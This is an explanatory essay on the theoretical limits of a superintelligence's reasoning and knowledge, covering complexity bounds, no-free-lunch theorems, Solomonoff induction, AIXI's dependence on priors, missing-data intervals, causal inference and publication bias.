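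*Logical Induction* shows that a reasoner can handle mathematical uncertainty in a principled way, but not that a particular superintelligence would be well calibrated about next year's conjectures. The paper's algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm could assign any finite number of bad probabilities and still meet those guarantees, so they do not indicate how good its probabilities are on a particular day.

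### Problems that are solvable but too large

For most practical problems a correct method exists, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it requires. The game of Go is a standard example. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated in 2016 that it has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that relativity and quantum theory limit any computer to about 1.4 × 10^50 operations per second for each kilogram of its mass. At that limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform about 10^75 operations per second. If it examined one position per operation, it would need about 2 × 10^95 seconds to cover them all, roughly 5 × 10^77 times the age of the universe.

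When the work needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with the problem's size, a modest increase in size can cancel out even an enormous improvement in hardware. A computer that could try every possible 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes would need about 4 × 10^71 years to try every 512-bit key.

These figures rule out only methods that check every case, and a good method can skip most cases. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their proof took about 10^14 calculations. Once a program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can ignore the other replies.

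Finding a very good answer often takes much less computation than proving that it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement would save less than 0.01 per cent. They finished proving that Helsgaun's route was already the shortest only in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

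Nobody knows whether hard problems of this kind have a fast general solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a route shorter than 900,000 units exists, any such route is a proof. Most researchers expect that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Many supposed limits on a superintelligence's planning therefore depend on a conjecture, unlike the proven result that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

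Conjectures about limits can turn out to be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions on yes-or-no choices can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes twice as much work with each additional choice, and the hypothesis says that every method's running time also grows exponentially in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. According to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, from Root.cz, the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that would still refute the hypothesis.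 The new algorithm is not fast enough to settle whether P equals NP.

AI systems have also produced evidence for limits. In November 2026 both companies released proofs that the permanent of a table of numbers cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, though the proven minimum is still far below the number used by the best known method. Lean has checked Anthropic's proof, but the company said that no human mathematician had, according to a statement quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

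### How much the limits matter in practice

Limits on logic and computation are only part of what would constrain a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light. Erasing information takes energy (Landauer's principle). Bremermann's limit applies to the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound to the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. |
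| Real time | Some experiments, such as those on organisms or economies, cannot be replaced by simulations and run at the world's own pace. Large simulations take time too. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically impossible in a finite space or with finite energy. Building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control. |
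| Complexity theory | Some problems cost too much to solve, at least in the worst case. |
| Logic | Gödel's theorems and the halting problem limit what anyone can compute or know. |

Some of these limits are much tighter than others. Under Landauer's principle, a room-temperature computer powered by all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could erase at most about 6 × 10^37 bits a second. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^75 operations that Bremermann's limit permits. Computing methods that erase almost no bits could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

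They also argue that theoretical limits are often exact but have little practical importance. They say a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess because that would require searching the whole game. Checkers was solved without such a search, which suggests that a proof for chess might not need one either, but even a far smaller search could be out of reach. This limit would hardly matter to an opponent, because programs already play superb chess using rules of thumb and a limited search.

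A negative result would be useful only if it covered problems that are hard both to solve and to approximate. Genewein and colleagues consider the theory of such problems much less developed, but it may now be advancing, since OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. He was fairly sure that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean certificate, but apparently no person had yet understood it.

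One problem it covers is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method known since the 1990s guarantees at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the proof is correct and P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee more for every network. This limit applies to the worst case, and the same method may do much better on a particular network.

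Encryption is a clearer exception, because a key that is almost right is useless. To read a well-encrypted message, a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key, and with real systems it might well manage one of these.

Genewein and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know in advance whether a problem has a good approximate solution. They illustrate this with data compression. Every file has a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and shorter programs can reproduce it only roughly. No general method can predict how good the rough versions will be, so the only way to find out is to run the programs. Likewise, for many practical problems, the only way to learn how well an approximation works may be to find it and test it.

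This makes it hard to set limits on what a superintelligence could do, and also hard to be confident that its plans would be close to the best. Success at chess does not show that equally good shortcuts exist for running an economy. The researchers who worked on the Swedish route knew by June 2003 how little they could still shorten it, because they had a lower bound on its length. Eurasia Review recommends that planning systems report such a bound with each plan when they have one. An economic plan might not have one, in which case a superintelligence could produce a better plan than any government has, but neither the system nor anyone else could tell how far that plan was from the best.

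## Why learning needs prior assumptions, and what the ideal learner guarantees

With unlimited computing power, a superintelligence could search the whole game of Go or try every encryption key, but it would still have to learn about the world from a limited number of observations. Observations alone do not determine what comes next, so every system that makes predictions has to assume something about how unseen cases relate to the ones it has seen.

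### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several results about machine learning, now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible pattern in the unseen cases counts equally, all learning methods predict those cases equally well on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not.

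Suppose someone has tried five kinds and disliked them all. They could like or dislike each of the other three, which gives eight possible outcomes. For each outcome, the table shows how many of the remaining kinds each of three prediction rules would get right.

| Which untried kinds are tasty | Rule: none is tasty | Rule: all are tasty | Rule: only the second is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 2 |
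| First only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First and third | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second and third | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other rule would also average 1.5, because each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight rows. The five bad bowls make no difference. Cross-validation is a standard procedure in which researchers hold back some of their data and choose the method that predicts it best. Wolpert concluded that choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst would be just as well justified.

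The result depends on giving all eight rows equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of mornings must put the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at 50%, even after seeing ten thousand sunrises. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that learning is impossible in such a universe, which explains why no method of learning beats any other there.

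Even a moderate belief in regularity changes the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three untried kinds are bad like the first five, and that otherwise the eight rows are equally likely. The rule "none is tasty" is then correct for 2.25 of the three kinds on average, compared with 0.75 for "all are tasty".

Wolpert accepted that some methods work better than others in the real world, but he held that people who rely on a method must argue that the world suits it. They cannot point to its past success, because, as Hume saw, that would assume that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting also needs a justification, and that Wolpert never supplied one. They defend the weaker claim that, for any method that makes predictions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well.

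The theorems therefore do little to limit a superintelligence in a world as regular as ours appears to be. But its predictions would still depend on an assumption about which regularities to expect, however intelligent it was.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general assumption, that some computer program could generate whatever the learner observes. His method, as Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out, works roughly as follows:

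1. Write the observations as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Choose a reference machine, meaning a universal computer or programming language that can run any program. Every program for this machine counts as a hypothesis about how the string continues.
3. Give a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2^−n, as in Legg and Hutter's score.
4. When a new digit arrives, discard every program that predicted a different one.
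5. To predict the next digit, add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of all that remain.

For example, suppose the shortest program for an endless string of zeros is 20 bits long, and the shortest program for ten zeros followed by endless ones is 30 bits long. The 20-bit program starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. Both programs predict the first ten zeros. If they were the only hypotheses, the learner would then give an eleventh zero a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%. If a 1 came instead, the learner would rule out the 20-bit program and expect ones from then on.

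In a closely related version that deals with chance, the programs calculate probabilities, and the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to what happened.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a program could calculate those probabilities. Hutter, in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, calls this Solomonoff's central result. For strings of zeros and ones, the bound on the total expected squared error is

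$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

Here M_t is the learner's probability that digit *t* is a 1, and μ_t is the true probability, both given the digits so far. K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process.

In the proof, the true process is one of the hypotheses and starts with a weight of at least 2^−K. The learner therefore gives any string a probability of at least 2^−K times the true probability. So the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the learner's is at most K ln 2, however long the string is. The average of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each digit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error on that digit. The total expected squared error is therefore at most (K ln 2)/2.

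If K is 1,000, the total can never exceed about 347. Because this total is finite over an endless string, the errors must shrink towards zero. Some digits may still be unpredictable. If the true process is a fair coin, the learner's probability approaches 50%, and the learner still guesses wrong half the time.

The bound also doesn't set a point by which the learner must become accurate. If its probability was wrong by 0.5 on every one of the first 1,000 digits, its total squared error would be 250, well within the limit for a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A description of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. For a process that takes ten million bits to describe, the bound is about 3.5 million. Actual errors may be far smaller, since a learner can learn the simpler parts of a process early, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

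K also depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, the bound for the example above could rise from 347 to about 1,040. This increase makes no difference in the long run, but it could matter a great deal to a learner with only a few hundred observations.

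### What AIXI maximises

Solomonoff's learner only predicts, but AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts and receives rewards. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler environments more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the results of its actions. At each step, it takes the next action in the plan with the highest expected total reward under the current weights. In effect, it follows the policy (a rule that gives an action for every possible history) with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Someone also has to decide how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and Genewein and colleagues note that this choice has no unique correct answer for tasks without an end.

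AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Suppose AIXI must make one irreversible choice between two doors, and its prior assigns a 90% chance to the prize being behind the left door and 10% to the right. AIXI goes left, which is the best choice given those odds. If the prize is behind the right door, AIXI gets nothing, and a much cruder agent that always goes right gets the prize.

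Agents with better information about their surroundings can therefore outperform AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge about roads, while Google's driving system starts with a good deal. Genewein and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They accept that a more specialised method may still do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to do better only when the range of tasks becomes broad enough.

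AIXI can consider only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI itself. It therefore cannot treat itself as part of the world or correctly model another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses both problems.

### When the ideal agent has a bad prior

AIXI's optimality is only as good as its prior, which depends on the reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by AIXI's inventor, shows how badly AIXI can go wrong when that machine is poorly chosen.

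They begin with any computable policy, however poor. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Finally, they choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very high weight. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

Suppose AIXI has to predict a string of binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right. Suppose also that the prior puts about 91% of the weight on the punishing environment and 9% on a normal mixture of all environments. Once AIXI has learned how the policy performs, it expects an average reward of about 0.33 from following the policy. It expects at most 0.09 from departing, since it sees a 91% chance of never getting a reward again. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy and does worse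 than random guessing, which would get half the digits right.

More data would not help. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the normal mixture produce identical observations, so their relative weights never change. AIXI could learn that there is no punishment only by departing from the policy, which it never does. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it predicts. AIXI would avoid it too if it cared only about its next reward, because the threat of later punishment would not affect its choice.

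Leike and Hutter also conclude that Legg and Hutter's score depends on the choice of reference machine. For some reference machines, an AIXI built with a different machine scores close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

The other conclusion concerns Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls it a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are possible. If two policies ever act differently, some computable environment rewards the first policy's action forever and punishes the second's. Decision theory's least controversial rule is to discard any option that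 another matches in every environment and beats in at least one, and under these conditions it would not rule out any policy.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Allowing only machines that can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short translator would not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, which could do so with a translator of just 4 bits. Requiring a short translator in the other direction as well would exclude dogmas that take many bits to describe, but not simple ones such as "do nothing". Such a test also needs a trusted machine to start from. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine without one, and found that his method had no solution.

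Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version that, with any reference machine, eventually does as well on average over time as the best policy could from the agent's situation at that point. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent could meet it by falling into a trap where every policy gets almost no reward. Lattimore's agent must also take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

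Real systems do not start with a bare reference machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a system on as much data as possible from interesting sources may reduce the problem. That would probably prevent the kind of arbitrary dogma Leike and Hutter describe. It would be less effective against a false belief found throughout the training data, especially if the belief leads the system to avoid the experiment that would refute it.

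### Whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true

Solomonoff's learner and AIXI both favour hypotheses with short programs. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in vastly different ways. They suspect that superintelligent machines might differ too. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, under any definition of simplicity. Simple and complex things coexist in nature, as elementary particles and the galaxies they make up do.

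Simplicity remains vague even when it is measured by program length. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The green hypothesis is simpler in English, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the longer definition. Neth points out that programming languages differ in the same way, so a hypothesis that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat the no-free-lunch theorems as a formal version of Goodman's puzzle.

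Defenders of Occam's razor can point out that some preference for simpler hypotheses is unavoidable. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 competing hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.001 or more. In an infinite list of hypotheses ordered by length, the probabilities must eventually fall towards zero. But the most probable hypothesis could still be a million bits long, so this argument does not justify Solomonoff's particular weights.

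Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends the razor without assuming that the truth is simple. The defence applies to classes of hypotheses and measures a class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can fit every possible combination of yes and no labels. Suppose a doctor uses one blood measurement to predict whether a drug will help. Rules of the form "yes above a certain level" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can give "yes" to the patient with the lower of two measurements and "no" to the other. Rules of the form "yes between two levels" have a VC dimension of 2.

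A class with a lower VC dimension needs fewer examples. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class, the doctor needs a number of examples roughly proportional to

$$\frac{d-\ln\delta}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

where *d* is the VC dimension. If δ is 5%, raising *d* from 10 to 100 makes this figure about eight times as large. The guarantee holds whatever the true pattern is, provided that the examples are independent and come from the same population as the later cases.

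However, the guarantee concerns only the best rule in the class, and that rule may be poor. Suppose patients' measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 90, and the drug helps only those between 30 and 60. The best rule of the form "yes above a certain level" is then wrong for a third of patients, however many the doctor studies. The class of rules of the form "yes between two levels" contains the right one, but takes more data to learn. The doctor should use the simplest class that is likely to contain a good rule, and judging which class that is takes prior knowledge.

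This defence only partly answers Dominitz and Manski. They quote Sterkenburg's conclusion and emphasise his statement that the argument does not assume the true hypothesis is simple. The argument gives a reason to learn from a small class of rules, but the guarantee would be the same if each rule in the class were complicated. Sterkenburg accepts this. He finds no robust way to define the simplicity of a single hypothesis, let alone a reason to think it a sign of truth.

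A supporter of Solomonoff can make a similar defence. His bound holds whether the true process is simple or complex, and complexity only slows learning. On this view, preferring short programs does little harm if the world turns out to be complicated, though the preference still affects what the learner believes while it is learning.

### Whether ideal reasoners must agree

Two ideal reasoners with the same prior and the same evidence must agree, because they do the same calculation. If their priors differ, whether they agree depends on how much evidence they have and what their priors rule out.

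Solomonoff learners with different reference machines converge as they see more of the same data. Each gives some weight to every hypothesis the other considers, since it can run the other's programs with a translator. A theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that, with probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities therefore shrinks to zero. Early on, they can still disagree sharply. After ten 0s, one learner might be almost certain that the next digit is 0 and the other almost certain that it is 1.

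No real system can be a Solomonoff learner, because no program can calculate the learner's prior. Real systems would have to use computable approximations, and Neth argues that these need not converge. He relies on a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam that resembles the halting problem proof involving program D. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a string by always choosing the digit that the predictor considers less likely, or either digit if it gives them equal odds. The predictor then never gives the correct next digit a probability above 50%.

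Every computable predictor thus has some pattern that it can never learn, although another predictor might learn it easily. If two predictors rule out different patterns, they may never agree, even with the same evidence. A 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of them must assign some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see more of the same evidence. Designers could make their systems converge by having them all rule out the same patterns, but then none of the systems could learn those patterns.

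Agents with different priors may also receive different evidence. If one AIXI tries a new treatment and another avoids it because its prior makes the trial look disastrous, only the first finds out whether the treatment works.

The two superintelligences whose estimates for the city's flood barrier are 90% and 60% could therefore both have reasoned correctly from the same storm records. The council would learn more by asking which assumptions explain the gap, and whether an affordable test could narrow it before construction starts. If both estimates were 90%, the council should also ask whether the systems started from different priors or the same one.

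## What can be concluded from the information already available

A real superintelligence could start with the scientific literature, public databases and whatever records its owners let it read, rather than learning about the world from scratch. People have drawn only some of the conclusions that this material supports, so a system that could read all of it might make many discoveries without collecting new data. But some questions can't be answered from this material, however capable the system is.

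### Connections that nobody had noticed

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, published a medical hypothesis based entirely on other people's papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two sets of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

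In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and a person who spent a minute on each pair would need roughly 950,000 years. A superintelligence could presumably find many more links like Swanson's, but it would also find many false ones that look just as good. For example, people with high levels of HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raises HDL. These facts suggest that torcetrapib should prevent heart attacks, but in 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients because more patients were dying with the drug than without it.

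A more recent case involves data instead of papers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent found a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to a gene for this type of enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein.

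The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. A Turkish summary of the same reporting, Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the finding by its own reasoning or partly through his team's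 work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of it.

If Anthropic is right, the case resembles Swanson's, because the pattern was in a database and nobody had published it. If Claude did draw on the Copenhagen findings, the case is much weaker evidence of what a system can discover by itself. Either way, the DNA sequences did not reveal what the enzyme system does. Anthropic says its function is still unknown, and human scientists are doing the experiments.

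### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets an upper limit on what anyone can learn by analysing data. Let X be what someone wants to know, Y the data, and Z a conclusion they draw from the data. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. This result, called the data-processing inequality, means that no calculation on a set of data can provide more information about the world than the data already contain.

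For example, suppose half the patients with a certain symptom have a disease, and a blood test is right for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Before the test, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a patient has the disease. The test result removes about 0.53 bits of it on average, and no analysis of that result can remove more. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise the total to about 0.74 bits.

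Y includes everything the analyst knows that bears on the question, including background knowledge. The inequality doesn't measure how much of the available information people already use. An encrypted message may contain all the information in the original text, in this technical sense, even if nobody can read it. Likewise, the evidence for Swanson's hypothesis was already in the journals. A superintelligence could therefore greatly outperform people where they have used their data badly, but not where the data contain nothing relevant.

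### Missing data

Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data shows exactly how much a set of answers can leave open. Suppose a share *r* of the people in a survey respond, and a share *a* of those who respond say yes. If *m* is the unknown share who would have said yes among the rest, the share for everyone is

$$ar + m(1-r)$$

We know *a* and *r* from the survey, but *m* could be anything from 0 to 1. The true share therefore lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *r*), and the width of this interval is the share of people who did not respond.

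If 60% of a poll's respondents say yes and 67% of the people contacted responded, the true share is between 40% and 73%. If only 2% responded, it is between about 1% and 99%. Dominitz and Manski report that response rates below 2% are now common in American election polls. In one poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had responded. Without further assumptions, his true support could have been between 0.7% and 99.4%.

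Surveying more people would not narrow these intervals. Increasing the number of respondents from 1,500 to 150,000 would cut the usual margin of error from about 2.5 percentage points to about 0.25, but at a response rate of 67% the interval would still be 33 points wide.

Assumptions about the people who did not respond can narrow the interval:

| Assumption about those who did not respond | 67% respond | 2% respond |
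|---|---|---|
| None | 40% to 73% | 1% to 99% |
| Their share of yes is within 10 points of the respondents' | 57% to 63% | 50% to 70% |
| Their share of yes is the same as the respondents' | 60% | 60% |

Pollsters usually make the last assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", within groups such as people of the same age and education. It produces a single precise number, but the precision comes from the assumption. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The middle row is therefore more credible, but someone still has to justify the 10 points. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could do this by following up people who did not respond and comparing the polls with election results.

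Economists have long had reason to doubt that data are missing at random. For example, if half the adults in a town could earn $10 an hour, the other half could earn $20, and nobody will work for less than $15, then every recorded wage is $20, even though the adults could earn only $15 on average.

The same calculation applies when comparing two drugs, because the records don't show how each patient would have done on the drug they didn't take. If 30% of patients take drug A and 70% of those recover, the recovery rate if everyone took A could be anywhere from 21% to 91%. If the other 70% take drug B and 60% of those recover, the range for B is 42% to 72%. Either drug could be better, and with two treatments and no further assumptions, this remains true however many patients the records cover.

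A randomised trial solves this problem by making the two groups alike on average. In practice, as Dominitz and Manski point out, some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned and others drop out, so some data are still missing.

### Whether machines could do better than people

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that systems based on current machine learning will handle missing data better than people do. The published methods they found mostly delete incomplete records, give some records extra weight, or fill the gaps with artificial values, and usually assume that data are missing at random. They found none that used weaker assumptions and reported an interval. They also think machine learning researchers have paid far more attention to the quantity of data than its quality.

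Dominitz and Manski argue that recording more about each person can make the "missing at random" assumption less plausible. Some statisticians believe that extra information makes it more plausible, but Dominitz and Manski say this belief has no general foundation. If they are right, a system with thousands of facts about everyone would not necessarily have solved the problem of missing data.

For example, suppose half of a city's residents support a flood barrier, and half of the residents answer a survey about it, regardless of their opinion. The missing answers are therefore missing at random. The analyst then adds a mailing list that consists of everyone who supports the barrier and everyone who answered the survey. On that list, half of the people who answered support the barrier, but everyone who didn't answer does. An analyst who assumed the two groups were alike would greatly underestimate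 support among those who didn't answer.

These criticisms apply more to current methods than to what a superintelligence might do. The interval is easy to calculate, and a system that had read the econometrics literature could report it. It might also choose better assumptions than people do, because it could study thousands of old surveys whose missing answers later became known. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods and that some future form of AI may find an approach that people cannot yet imagine.

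A system that designs and runs new studies would have a stronger answer, because it could collect the different kind of data the problem requires. It could match a survey to tax records, send interviewers to people who hadn't responded, or organise a randomised trial. If it got answers from half the missing third, the interval would shrink from 33 points to 16.5. But people could still refuse to answer. Even a perfect trial measures average effects, not how a particular patient would have done on the other drug.

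### Telling cause from effect

Complete data can also leave a question open. In an invented group of 100 people, 40 have both insomnia and depression, 10 have only insomnia, 10 have only depression, and 40 have neither. At least two explanations fit these numbers:

- Insomnia causes depression. Half the people have insomnia, and depression follows in 80% of them, compared with 20% of the others.
- Depression causes insomnia. Half the people have depression, and insomnia follows in 80% of them, compared with 20% of the others.

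Both explanations predict the same four numbers because P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) both equal the joint probability P(x, y). Collecting data from a billion people would not change that. Something else, such as chronic pain, could instead cause both conditions.

The difference matters to a doctor because curing everyone's insomnia would reduce depression from 50% of the group to 20% under the first explanation, but would not change it under the second. A superintelligence that knew only the four numbers would have to rely on its prior assumptions to choose between the explanations.

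More detailed observations can help. Knowing which condition came first would be useful, although early depression might disturb sleep before anyone diagnosed it. Researchers also look for outside influences on just one of the two. If night-time roadworks caused insomnia in some streets and depression then rose there, that would be evidence for the first explanation, provided the roadworks affect mood only by disturbing sleep. Dominitz and Manski caution that such assumptions are often doubtful, and that the results may apply only to people whom the outside influence affects. A trial of the insomnia treatment would be more direct.

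### A perfect reader of unreliable studies

Published research is also a biased sample, because researchers and journals have tended to publish positive results and leave out negative ones. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) points out that correctly updating on data from a biased sample may make a reasoner's predictions worse.

Suppose trials of a drug that works come out positive 80% of the time, and trials of one that doesn't work come out positive 5% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds finds three published trials, all positive. If these are the only trials that were run, the odds that the drug works are 4,096 to 1. If researchers ran ten trials and left seven negative ones unpublished, the odds are about 13 to 1 that it doesn't work. A perfect reader would consider both possibilities but could not tell from the three papers alone which was true.

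Erick Turner and colleagues measured this effect for antidepressants in 2008. Drug companies had registered 74 trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, which judged 51% of them positive. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive. The researchers could make this comparison because the agency had records that the journals lacked.

Careful reading can correct part of the problem. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published experiments. The effect was statistically significant in 97 of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Anna Dreber and colleagues had run betting markets on 41 of the repeats before the results were known, and the prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes. A superintelligence might well do better than these traders, for example by spotting implausible statistics. It would still need someone to repeat an experiment when the original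 report contained no sign that the result was false.

### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people vastly underestimate how much a superintelligence could infer from a little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 receive a series of pictures encoded in the flickering of stars. The pictures contain about 4.2 million bits each and arrive ten years apart. Physicists there eventually work out the laws of the five-dimensional world that the pictures show.

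Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes the claim to mean that the system would consider Newton's theory of gravity highly probable after three frames, and Einstein's fairly probable after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. He accepts that a few frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that, each new frame adds less than the one before.

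In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two falling apples show no visible attraction. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. With no other forces, each would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives an even smaller distance because he does not divide the force by the apple's mass.) One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, nearly a million times the distance each apple would move. A light breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than gravity pulls them together, and a system without any information about wind could not subtract its effect.

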